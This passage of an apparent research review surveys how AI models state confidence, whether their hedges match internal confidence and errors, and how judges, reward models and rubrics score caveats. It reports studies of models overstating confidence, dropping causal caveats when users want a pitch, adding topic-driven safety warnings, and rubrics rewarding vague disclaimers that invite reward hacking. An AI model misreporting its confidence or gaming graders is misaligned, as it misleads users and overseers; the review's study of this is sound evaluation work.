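Because both models are calibrated, each Brier score is the average of q(1 − q). This gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for Model A and (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 ≈ 0.15 for Model B.

Model B's AUROC is based on comparing each right answer with each wrong one. Model B gave the higher of its two confidence levels to 475 of its 700 right answers (67.9%) and the lower to 275 of its 300 wrong answers (91.7%). The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 0.679 × 0.917 = 62.2% of pairs. The two answers tie in another 35.1%, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.622 + 0.351/2 ≈ 0.80. Every pair from Model A is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

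Model A's 70% is like a caveat attached to every answer. It is accurate on average but doesn't indicate which answers to check, so a reader with time to check 500 would find only about 150 of the 300 errors. With Model B, the reader could check the 500 answers given at 45% and find 275. A test that reports only calibration error gives both models the same score, so a developer who tunes for that figure has no reason to replace a uniform warning with one that varies by answer.

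### Where the scores mislead

ECE depends on how answers are binned. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* uses 15 that hold equal numbers of answers. Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 92% confidence on half its questions and is right on 98% of them, then gives 98% on the other half and is right on 92%. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0 even though the model is less accurate when its confidence is higher. This is a risk for models whose answers nearly all fall in the top bin.

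Narrow bins contain fewer answers, so chance pushes the ECE up. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that taking absolute values can turn sampling noise into apparent error even for a perfect forecaster. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.07 on average. The lowest model ECE in *ConfidenceBench*, which has 200 questions, is 0.067. The answers in that benchmark weren't spread evenly, so the noise is probably smaller, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between its leading models means little.

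A more basic limit is that a real question has only one outcome. If a model gives an event an 86% chance and it doesn't happen, that case alone can't show whether 86% was a bad estimate. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using simulated cases, such as a memo about a submitted paper whose chance of acceptance is exactly 0.860 given what the memo reveals. They can then compare each forecast with the true probability. Among 16 models, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review and Sonnet 5.5 on the other two subjects, credit risk and hidden messages between AI agents. However, a model that forecasts outside events well may still misjudge how likely its own answers are to be right.

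A change in the base rate, the share of answers that are right, affects some scores but not others. Suppose Model B moves to a test on which it gets only half the questions right, and the mix of 95% and 45% confidence stays the same among its right answers and among its wrong answers. Its AUROC stays at 0.80, but its ECE rises from 0 to 0.14 because it is now right on 89% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence and 26% of those it gives at 45%.

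In practice, harder questions usually change the mix as well. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* reports an AUROC from token probabilities of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages. The gap may reflect a failure of confidence in those languages, but the study doesn't settle the cause. The gap almost vanished when only the hardest English questions were kept, so that accuracy matched. Most of it returned when questions were matched by their difficulty in English, but the models still got more of the African-language questions wrong.

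The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, so someone who knows nothing can score better than a model that is usually right. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse, at 0.191, although it got 67% of the questions right. A fairer baseline is a forecaster that always states the model's average accuracy, 67%, which would score 0.22.

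Papers also define the score differently. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) sums the squared errors over all answer options, so the same random guesser scores 0.75 instead of 0.1875.

Another mistake is to score the model's answer against a different event from the one it was asked about. Siddiq and colleagues ask a model how likely its code is to be secure, assuming that it passes the functional tests. But they count the code as secure only if it both passes those tests and resists the attack. Suppose a model's code passes the tests half the time and is secure in 90% of those cases. The correct answer is 90%, but the label will be positive only 45% of the time, so a model that answers correctly will appear overconfident by 45 percentage points.

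The grader can also be wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on questions about a folder of financial documents that included irrelevant files. The models stated a confidence of 80 or more on 72% of the answers graded wrong. But the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under provisional corrected scoring, the share fell to about 50%.

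Multiple-choice questions make calibration easier to measure, but they are less like the questions that call for technical answers. With four options, a model that knows nothing can guess, state 25% confidence and be roughly calibrated, whereas an open question has no fixed chance of a correct guess. One *ConfidenceBench* question asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. On questions like this, the stronger models tended to give 25% but picked the right option far more often than that. The 25% matched how little they knew about the kiosk, but understated how well they could guess from a list. A developer's question about a database comes without a list, and the answer may contain ten claims, two of them wrong, which a single confidence number for the whole answer can't identify.

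### How well current models state their confidence

The longest-running public record is for HLE, the set of hard expert questions. When it launched in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the most accurate entry now gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%. (This is a root-mean-square version, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so it can't be compared directly with ECE.)

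Much of that improvement could have come from higher accuracy, without the models getting any better at judging their own answers. A model that states 90% confidence every time has a calibration error of 80 points when it is right 10% of the time and 35 points when it is right 55% of the time. The next two entries both get about 46% right, but one has a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%, so equally accurate models can differ greatly in how well they state their confidence. Some of the measured error may also come from mistakes in the answer key. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, though the benchmark's makers have since revised it.

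*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models, the newest from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score among the models at 0.103, with accuracies of 76% and 83% respectively. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. If Opus 4.6 had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, it would have scored about 0.18, so its stated confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released around the same time, scored 0.367, and its stated confidence had little relationship to whether it was right.

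*EarthRecord* (2026) has the most detailed figures for models from late 2026. It tests models on questions about four decades of change in satellite images and records their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers can be computed from stored data, and others require a map.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Confidence on map questions | Accuracy on map questions |
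|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 51% |

Most results in this table don't show overconfidence. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were about 16 points too cautious on map questions. Opus 5.5 was 23 points too cautious on computed questions, with an average confidence of 0.71 and an accuracy of 94%. Gemini 3 Flash, however, was about 25 points too confident on map questions. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore work very differently from one model to another. Gemini 3 Flash reported confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its runs, while Opus 5.5 did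 so in 2%. GPT-6 Astra reported confidence that high in 45% of its runs and was right in 99% of those.

In Sánchez's test on the financial documents, with only the relevant files in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 on all 123 answers. Its average was 98.5, but it was right 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90 on 97 answers, with an average of 94.5, and was right on 95% of them. It did worse when it stated 80 to 89, getting 13 of 20 right. The 123 answers come from 41 questions asked three times each, so they provide less evidence than 123 separate questions would. The faulty grader may also account for part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy.

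On an unfamiliar kind of task, a model's stated confidence can fail entirely as a guide to its accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge which of several passages a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. The task was narrow and designed to mislead, but for three of the models, someone who sent only the low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have picked the answers that needed review less.

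GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was severely overconfident when it forecast which research mathematics problems it could solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it choose 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Solving nine was a remarkable mathematical result, but the forecasts were very badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351. Forecasting 10% for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.09. The study may understate the overconfidence, because the model had picked problems it expected to settle in one or two sessions and the attempts ran for almost three weeks.

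The model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, so their order was still of some use. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. It solved three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%, and failed on the only one it rated at 90%. But it solved only nine problems in total, and with so few successes, a standard approximation puts the true AUROC between about 0.5 and 0.9. Even that range is calculated as if the problems were independent, although one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. A mathematician could reasonably use such ratings to decide what to try first, but not to predict what will work.

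## Whether hedging words match a model's confidence and its errors

Most answers come without a confidence number. When a developer asks whether an index will block writes, any doubt shows up in words such as "should" or "probably". Researchers compare those words either with the model's internal confidence, to measure faithfulness, or with whether the answer is right. Both comparisons require them to first score how sure a sentence sounds.

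### How a phrase becomes a number

Researchers usually measure how confident a sentence sounds by asking raters, either people or language models, to score it from 0 to 100. Raters can disagree widely, as they do over "possible", and an average hides that disagreement. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) preserve the disagreement by giving each phrase a spread of values.

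They built a lexicon of hedging phrases that runs from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". For each phrase, a model wrote 20 sentences around it, starting from statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." This stops raters from scoring the fact instead of the wording. Three small language models then rated every sentence three times, which gave up to 180 scores per phrase. To these scores the researchers fitted a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

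Mean = α / (α + β)

Concentration = α + β

The mean is how sure the phrase sounds on average, and the concentration is how closely the raters agree. Suppose two phrases both have a mean of 0.7. If the first has a concentration of 50, about two thirds of its ratings fall between 0.64 and 0.76. If the second has a concentration of 5, the range is roughly 0.51 to 0.89. The first phrase is the better choice for a writer who wants to convey a 70% chance.

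The model raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. This figure probably overstates how well the raters agree with people, because their prompt included human ratings of common phrases from the same earlier study that supplied the benchmark. The prompt also told the raters to score a sentence with no hedge near 100, which matters a good deal because most sentences that models write have no hedge.

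The method can also use the lexicon to reword an answer to match a given confidence score. It corrects the score using questions with known answers, finds the five phrases whose distributions are closest to it, and has a model rewrite the answer with those phrases as a guide. When the researchers gave the rewriting model only α and β, without the lexicon, the new wording matched the intended confidence much less closely.

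Yeh and colleagues call one of their measures "faithfulness", but it compares wording with the truth, not with internal confidence. It treats the Beta distribution as a reader's belief, updates that belief once the reader learns whether the answer was right, and measures how far it had to move:

Divergence = (α + β) × KL(belief after ‖ belief before)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Multiplying it by the concentration penalizes a wrong answer more when everyone reads it as confident. Rewriting cut this divergence by up to 66% on average when the correction came from the same kind of question. This report classes that result under calibration because it concerns errors.

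### Putting a known probability into words

A model that hedges its own answer has to judge how sure it is and then put that into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the second step. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, each list presented as another system's forecast of a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a sighting of the northern lights. For each list, the model picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also picked one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The score was based on how often higher values got stronger phrases, with a penalty for phrases the model never used. A perfect score is 1.

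GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood. The score depends only on how a model orders the phrases, so a model could get 0.96 while using every phrase too strongly. But GPT-5.4 also stayed within 8 percentage points, on average, of the values that experts attach to these phrases. Qwen3-32B came second with 0.78. Most of the others were small open models and did much worse. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was.

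No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing phrases from the middle of the list, such as "somewhat certain". Putting the key statistics in the prompt didn't raise the scores, which suggests that the models had trouble choosing words rather than doing the arithmetic.

But the uncertainty test was harder than it looks. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked the forecasts by variance instead of concentration, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The forecasts also differed little in absolute terms. Even the most uncertain ones had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a model that never wrote "completely uncertain" lost marks for omitting a phrase that fitted almost nothing in the test. The likelihood result is firmer, and it shows that at least one model from early 2026 can match a probability to a phrase when given the probability.

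### Scoring faithfulness claim by claim

For a model's own answers, nobody supplies the probability. Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way to score faithfulness in 2024 and tried it on commercial models with two sets of short questions. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended it to 16 models and ten datasets. Their version has four steps:

1. A judge model splits the answer into separate claims.
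2. The judge rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1.
3. The tested model answers the same question 20 more times. For each claim, a new answer counts as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. The average is the model's internal confidence in that claim.
4. The faithfulness of the answer is 1 minus the average gap between the two figures:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

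Suppose a model writes, "The command won't block writes, and the index will probably take ten minutes to build." The first claim sounds fully decisive and all 20 further answers support it, so the gap between decisiveness and internal confidence is 0. For the second claim, eight answers support ten minutes, eight contradict it and four give no time, so internal confidence is 0.5. If the judge rates the decisiveness of "will probably" at 0.7, the gap is 0.2 and the whole answer scores 0.9. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.5 and the score would fall to 0.75.

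A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for models that answer mostly easy questions, where blunt wording and high confidence happen to match. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten bands by internal confidence, give each band equal weight, and call the resulting average cMFG. The first four rows below show the scores that different wording habits would produce for single-claim answers if all ten bands contain answers. The remaining rows show measured results.

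| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Every claim stated flatly | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness chosen at random | 0.67 |
| The same medium hedge on every claim | 0.75 |
| Words always match internal confidence | 1.00 |
| 16 models, no request to express doubt | 0.36–0.54 |
| 16 models, best simple request for each dataset | 0.50–0.62 |
| Four models on PopQA, MetaFaith prompts | 0.63–0.75 |

Without special instructions, the models mostly answered without hedging, even when their repeated answers to the same question disagreed, so most scores were close to 0.5 or lower. Asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, and the exact wording of the request made little difference. The MetaFaith prompts, which describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give it examples of hedging language, helped more. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a basic request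 and 0.75 with these prompts.

The table shows that a model could reach 0.75 by putting the same half-hearted hedge on every claim, which is a reason to be careful with that gain. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from such uniform hedging. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept only the encouragement to hedge, GPT-4o-mini still got about 0.69, so roughly two thirds of its gain came from the hedging language alone.

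The judge that rates the wording is another weak point. Liu and colleagues tested several judges on 300 answers with a hedge added, and compared their scores with human ratings of how decisive each hedge sounded. Their chosen judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the prompt from the 2024 study. The earliest faithfulness scores therefore contain a lot of noise from how the wording was rated.

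### Why better calibration can leave the wording unfaithful

Calibration methods usually adjust a model's confidence number but not its wording. For example, a model might name an obsolete command without hedging, then repeat it on 14 of 20 further tries. That agreement gives an internal confidence of 0.7, while the wording scores 1.0 for confidence, so the gap is 0.3. If answers with this level of agreement are right only half the time, a calibration method would correctly lower the internal confidence to 0.5, which widens the gap to 0.5. The model would also have to add a hedge to keep the answer faithful to its confidence.

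Liu and colleagues applied three calibration methods to four models on four datasets. Temperature scaling, which learns a single correction factor from questions with known answers, raised faithfulness in eight of the 16 model-dataset combinations, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. The other two methods lowered faithfulness in every combination, from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.3, and one of them lowered it to as little as 0.10.

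Those last figures are too low to take at face value. For single-claim answers, even wording that matched the model's confidence as poorly as possible would average 0.25 if all ten confidence bands contained answers. Scores of 0.10 probably mean that the new confidence values bunched together and left some bands empty, so both the scoring and the wording affected the size of the drop.

In a second comparison, which did not involve the calibration methods, the researchers correlated each model's faithfulness across datasets with two measures of error in its internal confidence, ECE and the Brier score. They describe the correlations as mostly weak, below 0.25 in absolute value, but only 16 of the 32 are. Of the other 16, 15 were positive, meaning that the model's wording tended to be more faithful on datasets where its internal confidence was less accurate. Because faithful wording and accurate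 confidence can move in opposite directions, anyone who needs both has to measure both.

### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning of their own

The scores so far rest on the assumption that models use "perhaps" to express the same level of confidence as people do. A model might instead use the word consistently in its own way, for example always to mark answers it would repeat nine times out of ten. Readers could then learn what the word means in that model's answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency across 13 models and 11 datasets. They prompted the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure, then averaged the internal confidence of all sentences containing a given hedge.

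The average internal confidence for each hedge predicted a sentence's internal confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset. For GPT-5, the prediction was typically off by 11 percentage points, but the error rose to 26 points when the average came from a different dataset. For many of the models, the same phrase went with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "I think" signals more confidence in an easy quiz than in a hard one. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how hard the model finds the subject.

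The phrases also differed little from one another. Within a dataset, the spread of their averages was between 8% and 29% of the mean, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest spread. If its phrases averaged 0.8, a typical one would have been about 6 points from that average. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the smallest error across datasets, at 12 points, but a model is easy to predict when its phrases all mean nearly the same thing.

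For most models, the presence of a hedge carries some information about internal confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" carries very little. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of the phrases had an average correlation of 0.86 from one dataset to another when the researchers counted "no hedge" as a phrase, but only 0.39 when they left it out. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation dropped from 0.88 to 0.27, though one of the smaller Qwen models showed no drop.

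Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. In all four, the phrases became harder to tell apart by internal confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spread of the phrases' average confidence fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. This would fit with such prompts raising the faithfulness score partly by making models hedge more evenly, though the study didn't test this directly.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

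Reasoning models often fill their written working with phrases like "wait" and "let me check". Gani and colleagues scored the faithfulness of that working step by step, using the three estimates of internal confidence described earlier. They also changed the averaging to cover only the range of confidence a model shows, which avoids empty bands. Their scores therefore can't be compared with those in the table above.

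To isolate the effect of reasoning, they compared two standard models with versions that other researchers had trained on worked solutions in mathematics and science. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from the models' hidden states:

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
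| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less sure, while their internal confidence rose slightly. Gani and colleagues conclude that the models learned a hesitant style in training that wasn't tied to real doubt. That seems plausible, because the training text was full of hesitation. But the confidence estimate may reflect how predictable a step is rather than how sure the model is of its solution. A model that nearly always writes "let me check the sign" at a certain point, for example, will assign those words a high probability.

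The choice of estimate affected other results too. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with the one based on repeated sampling. The MetaFaith prompts, which had helped ordinary models, barely changed the average faithfulness of reasoning models under any of the three estimates, though they made the answers somewhat more accurate.

### Whether wrong answers carry more hedges

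Readers rarely see a model's internal confidence, so they need hedges to indicate when an answer may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (May 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested this without asking the models to express doubt. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each with the main reference removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so any change in a model's behaviour came from the missing information and not from a harder question.

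Five models with downloadable weights answered both versions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Two people marked each answer as right, wrong or an abstention, and classified its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally") or assertive ("definitely").

On the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing detail or declined in 33.7% of cases and guessed in the rest, with little difference between models. Su and Cardie found a rate of only about 5% at best, probably because an ambiguous question can look complete, whereas "this chief" obviously leaves something out.

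| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was some evidence of an error. But only about one answer in six had a hedge, and checking only those would have missed 75.3% of the errors. The three-level code had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

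The hedges were least useful where the models were guessing. On complete questions, a wrong answer was 2.7 times as likely as a right one to have a hedge. On incomplete questions, that ratio fell to 1.7, because the models hedged more of their correct guesses without hedging many more of the wrong ones. (The small rise among wrong answers could easily be chance.)

The models hardly ever wrote the caveat that would have helped most. Of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions, only 27 (5.7%) stated which chief the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. A phrase as short as "Assuming you mean Geronimo" lets the reader spot a wrong guess immediately. The researchers counted these caveats by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some that were worded unusually, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

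Sadi and colleagues also asked the same models 50 harmless questions on safety topics, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and found a safety caveat in 91% of the answers. The figure was 94% when the user claimed to be a physician, so claimed expertise didn't reduce the warnings. A warning about bleach is often useful, but these warnings follow the subject of the question. They appeared about 16 times as often as a stated assumption did on questions that the models could only guess at.

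The 75.3% figure needs some care because the coders labelled plain statements "qualified" by default and put words like "likely" in the same category. Some answers the study counts as unhedged therefore contain a weak hedge. Yeh and colleagues' raters would score a plain statement near 100, so the same sentence can count as middling in one study and nearly certain in the other. The two coders also agreed poorly on wording at first, then perfectly after rereading the definitions and rescoring it.

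The researchers also had to correct the marking, because both coders had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit moved 247 replies into the abstention category. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even their complete versions were unanswerable. Excluding these questions lowered the error rates to 34% and 49%, but the gap between them remained.

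The result may not hold for other models and settings. None of the five models was a leading commercial one. The three reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the other two ran with reasoning switched off. All five were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request to be concise may well have discouraged caveats. Even within this group, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super, so the average doesn't describe every model well.

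### Caution that depends on the request

A model may also be able to identify a good reason for doubt but leave it out because the user seems to want something else. For *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios about companies that adopt AI, each describing a correlation that couldn't establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they were already trying to cut meetings.

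Four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received each scenario in two forms. The academic form asked for a logical examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical form asked what management should do and requested an answer usable in a meeting. Ten runs of each combination produced 480 answers.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it treated the correlation as a cause, 1 if it added only a general reservation such as "please consider carefully", 2 if it identified a specific alternative explanation, and 3 if it also explained what evidence was missing, such as a control group. Okumura counted scores of 2 or more as cautious, which roughly separates scoped limitations from vague disclaimers.

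| Model | Cautious, academic form | Cautious, practical form | Cautious after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, with new answers to the practical form. After each answer, Okumura sent one follow-up: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The follow-up didn't mention any particular flaw, but the models then identified one in most cases. Evidently they could produce the caveat but had not included it unprompted.

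In the first experiment, 34 of the 35 cautious answers to practical prompts came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user had already settled on a direction and wanted help with a proposal, a plan or an explanation, and only one of those 200 answers was cautious. This suggests that models express doubt more often when the question is open than when the user asks for a pitch, though a single scenario can't prove that the phrasing made the difference.

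The contrast between the two forms also overstates how much the setting matters. The academic prompt and the follow-up both included explicit questions about causal relationships, which revealed what kind of problem to look for. A fairer comparison would have used academic prompts with no mention of causes. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models tested, though Okumura's blind scores for 50 of its practical answers agreed with the judge's 90% of the time. The practical result is still worrying, because a manager who doesn't suspect a problem with the data has no reason to send the follow-up.

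### Missing caveats in public information

Similar omissions turn up in answers to everyday questions. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report on this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers assessed repeated answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

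The missing caveats often concerned place and time. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several chatbots gave the rule for one of them as if it applied across the UK. They also sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. In both cases, adding a few words, such as "in England" or "as of last year", would have made the answer accurate. Full Fact's test is small and covers only British questions, but it shows a kind of error that a confidence score may not catch, because a model can be rightly confident about the English rule and still mislead a reader in Scotland by not saying where the rule applies.

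## How automatic graders and rubrics treat caveats

Experts can't read every answer a model writes, so developers leave much of the grading to other models. How those graders treat caveats affects both benchmark scores and training.

The caveat in the headache answer is that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol and the user hasn't named theirs. It can help or hurt the answer, depending on whether the grader is a judge comparing two answers, a reward model, or a judge using a rubric.

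### Judges that compare two answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test called EMBER, which measures what a hedge costs an answer. The researchers took answers already known to be right or wrong and had GPT-4o add common hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the content. Five judge models graded the answers with and without the hedges. In one task, the judge had the answer key and decided whether a single answer was correct. In the other, it picked the correct answer from a pair. These are the results for correct answers (the single answers came from GPT-4):

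| Judge | Accepts a correct answer: plain | Hedged | Picks the correct answer from a pair: neither hedged | Only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Even with the answer key, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without hedges. When judges compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, every judge did worse if only the correct answer was hedged. When both answers were hedged, GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.1% of the time, almost the same as with no hedges. So in a comparison, a hedge mainly hurts an answer when the other answer has none.

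The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons when neither model hedged. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

This result is mainly of historical interest, because all five judges are out of date. It also has limited bearing on good caveats, because EMBER added hedges whether or not there was reason for doubt. One test answer expresses doubt that 53 is the first prime number after 50, and a judge asked for the better answer could reasonably mark that down. Some of the hedges sound like refusals ("I cannot provide a definitive answer, but"), which may explain part of GPT-4o's drop as a judge. EMBER didn't test caveats that add information, such as the one about the cold remedy.

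The hedges hardly affected the human graders in the same study. Nine annotators graded 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version. They graded 87.3% of the plain answers correctly and 87.0% of the hedged ones. But they had the answer key and judged only whether each answer was correct, not which of two answers they preferred, so the study doesn't show that people would have kept choosing GPT-4o.

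*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study, tested nine newer judges by arguing with them. In one task, the judges assessed how much an answer to a political question hedged. When told that three independent reviewers disagreed with them, they changed an average of 54% of their yes/no verdicts. On a five-point scale, they substantially changed 32% of their scores, usually by two points or more. But judges varied widely. Across all the kinds of pressure in the study, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its yes/no verdicts on hedging, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 12.5%.

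These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary grading, where nobody argues with the judge. Repeating a request, or changing it in ways that added no information, altered only 2–9% of verdicts across all the study's tasks, even though the study deliberately used items likely to leave judges unsure. The study also measures whether judges stick to their verdicts about hedging, not whether hedging lowers an answer's score, so it leaves open whether newer judges share the bias that EMBER found.

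### Reward models

A reward model gives the whole answer a single score, with no explanation. To find out how it treats the caveat about the cold remedy, a developer would have to score the answer with and without the caveat and take the difference. Many reward models turn a difference in scores into a predicted preference:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If adding the caveat lowered the score by 1, the model would predict that 27% of people prefer the version with the caveat.

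EMBER tested judges that read instructions and return a verdict, so its results may not carry over to reward models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that reward models tend to favour long answers and certain styles. A long caveat could therefore gain points for its length, whatever it contains.

### Rubrics checked item by item

Much of the recent research on rubrics uses HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for each one. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, list its seven themes, which include "context seeking" and "responding under uncertainty". Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the version that developers most often use as a training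 reward:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with only the positive weights in the bottom sum

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

Under this formula, a caveat earns points only if a criterion calls for it, and many criteria call for vague ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a language model to sort rubric criteria by what they check. "Safety disclaimers" made up 18.6% of the weight in HealthBench and 8.4% in a set of medical training rubrics. A typical criterion from the training rubrics requires the answer to advise consulting a healthcare provider before doing anything. The vague headache answer would meet that criterion, but an answer that only told the user to check the packet for paracetamol would not.

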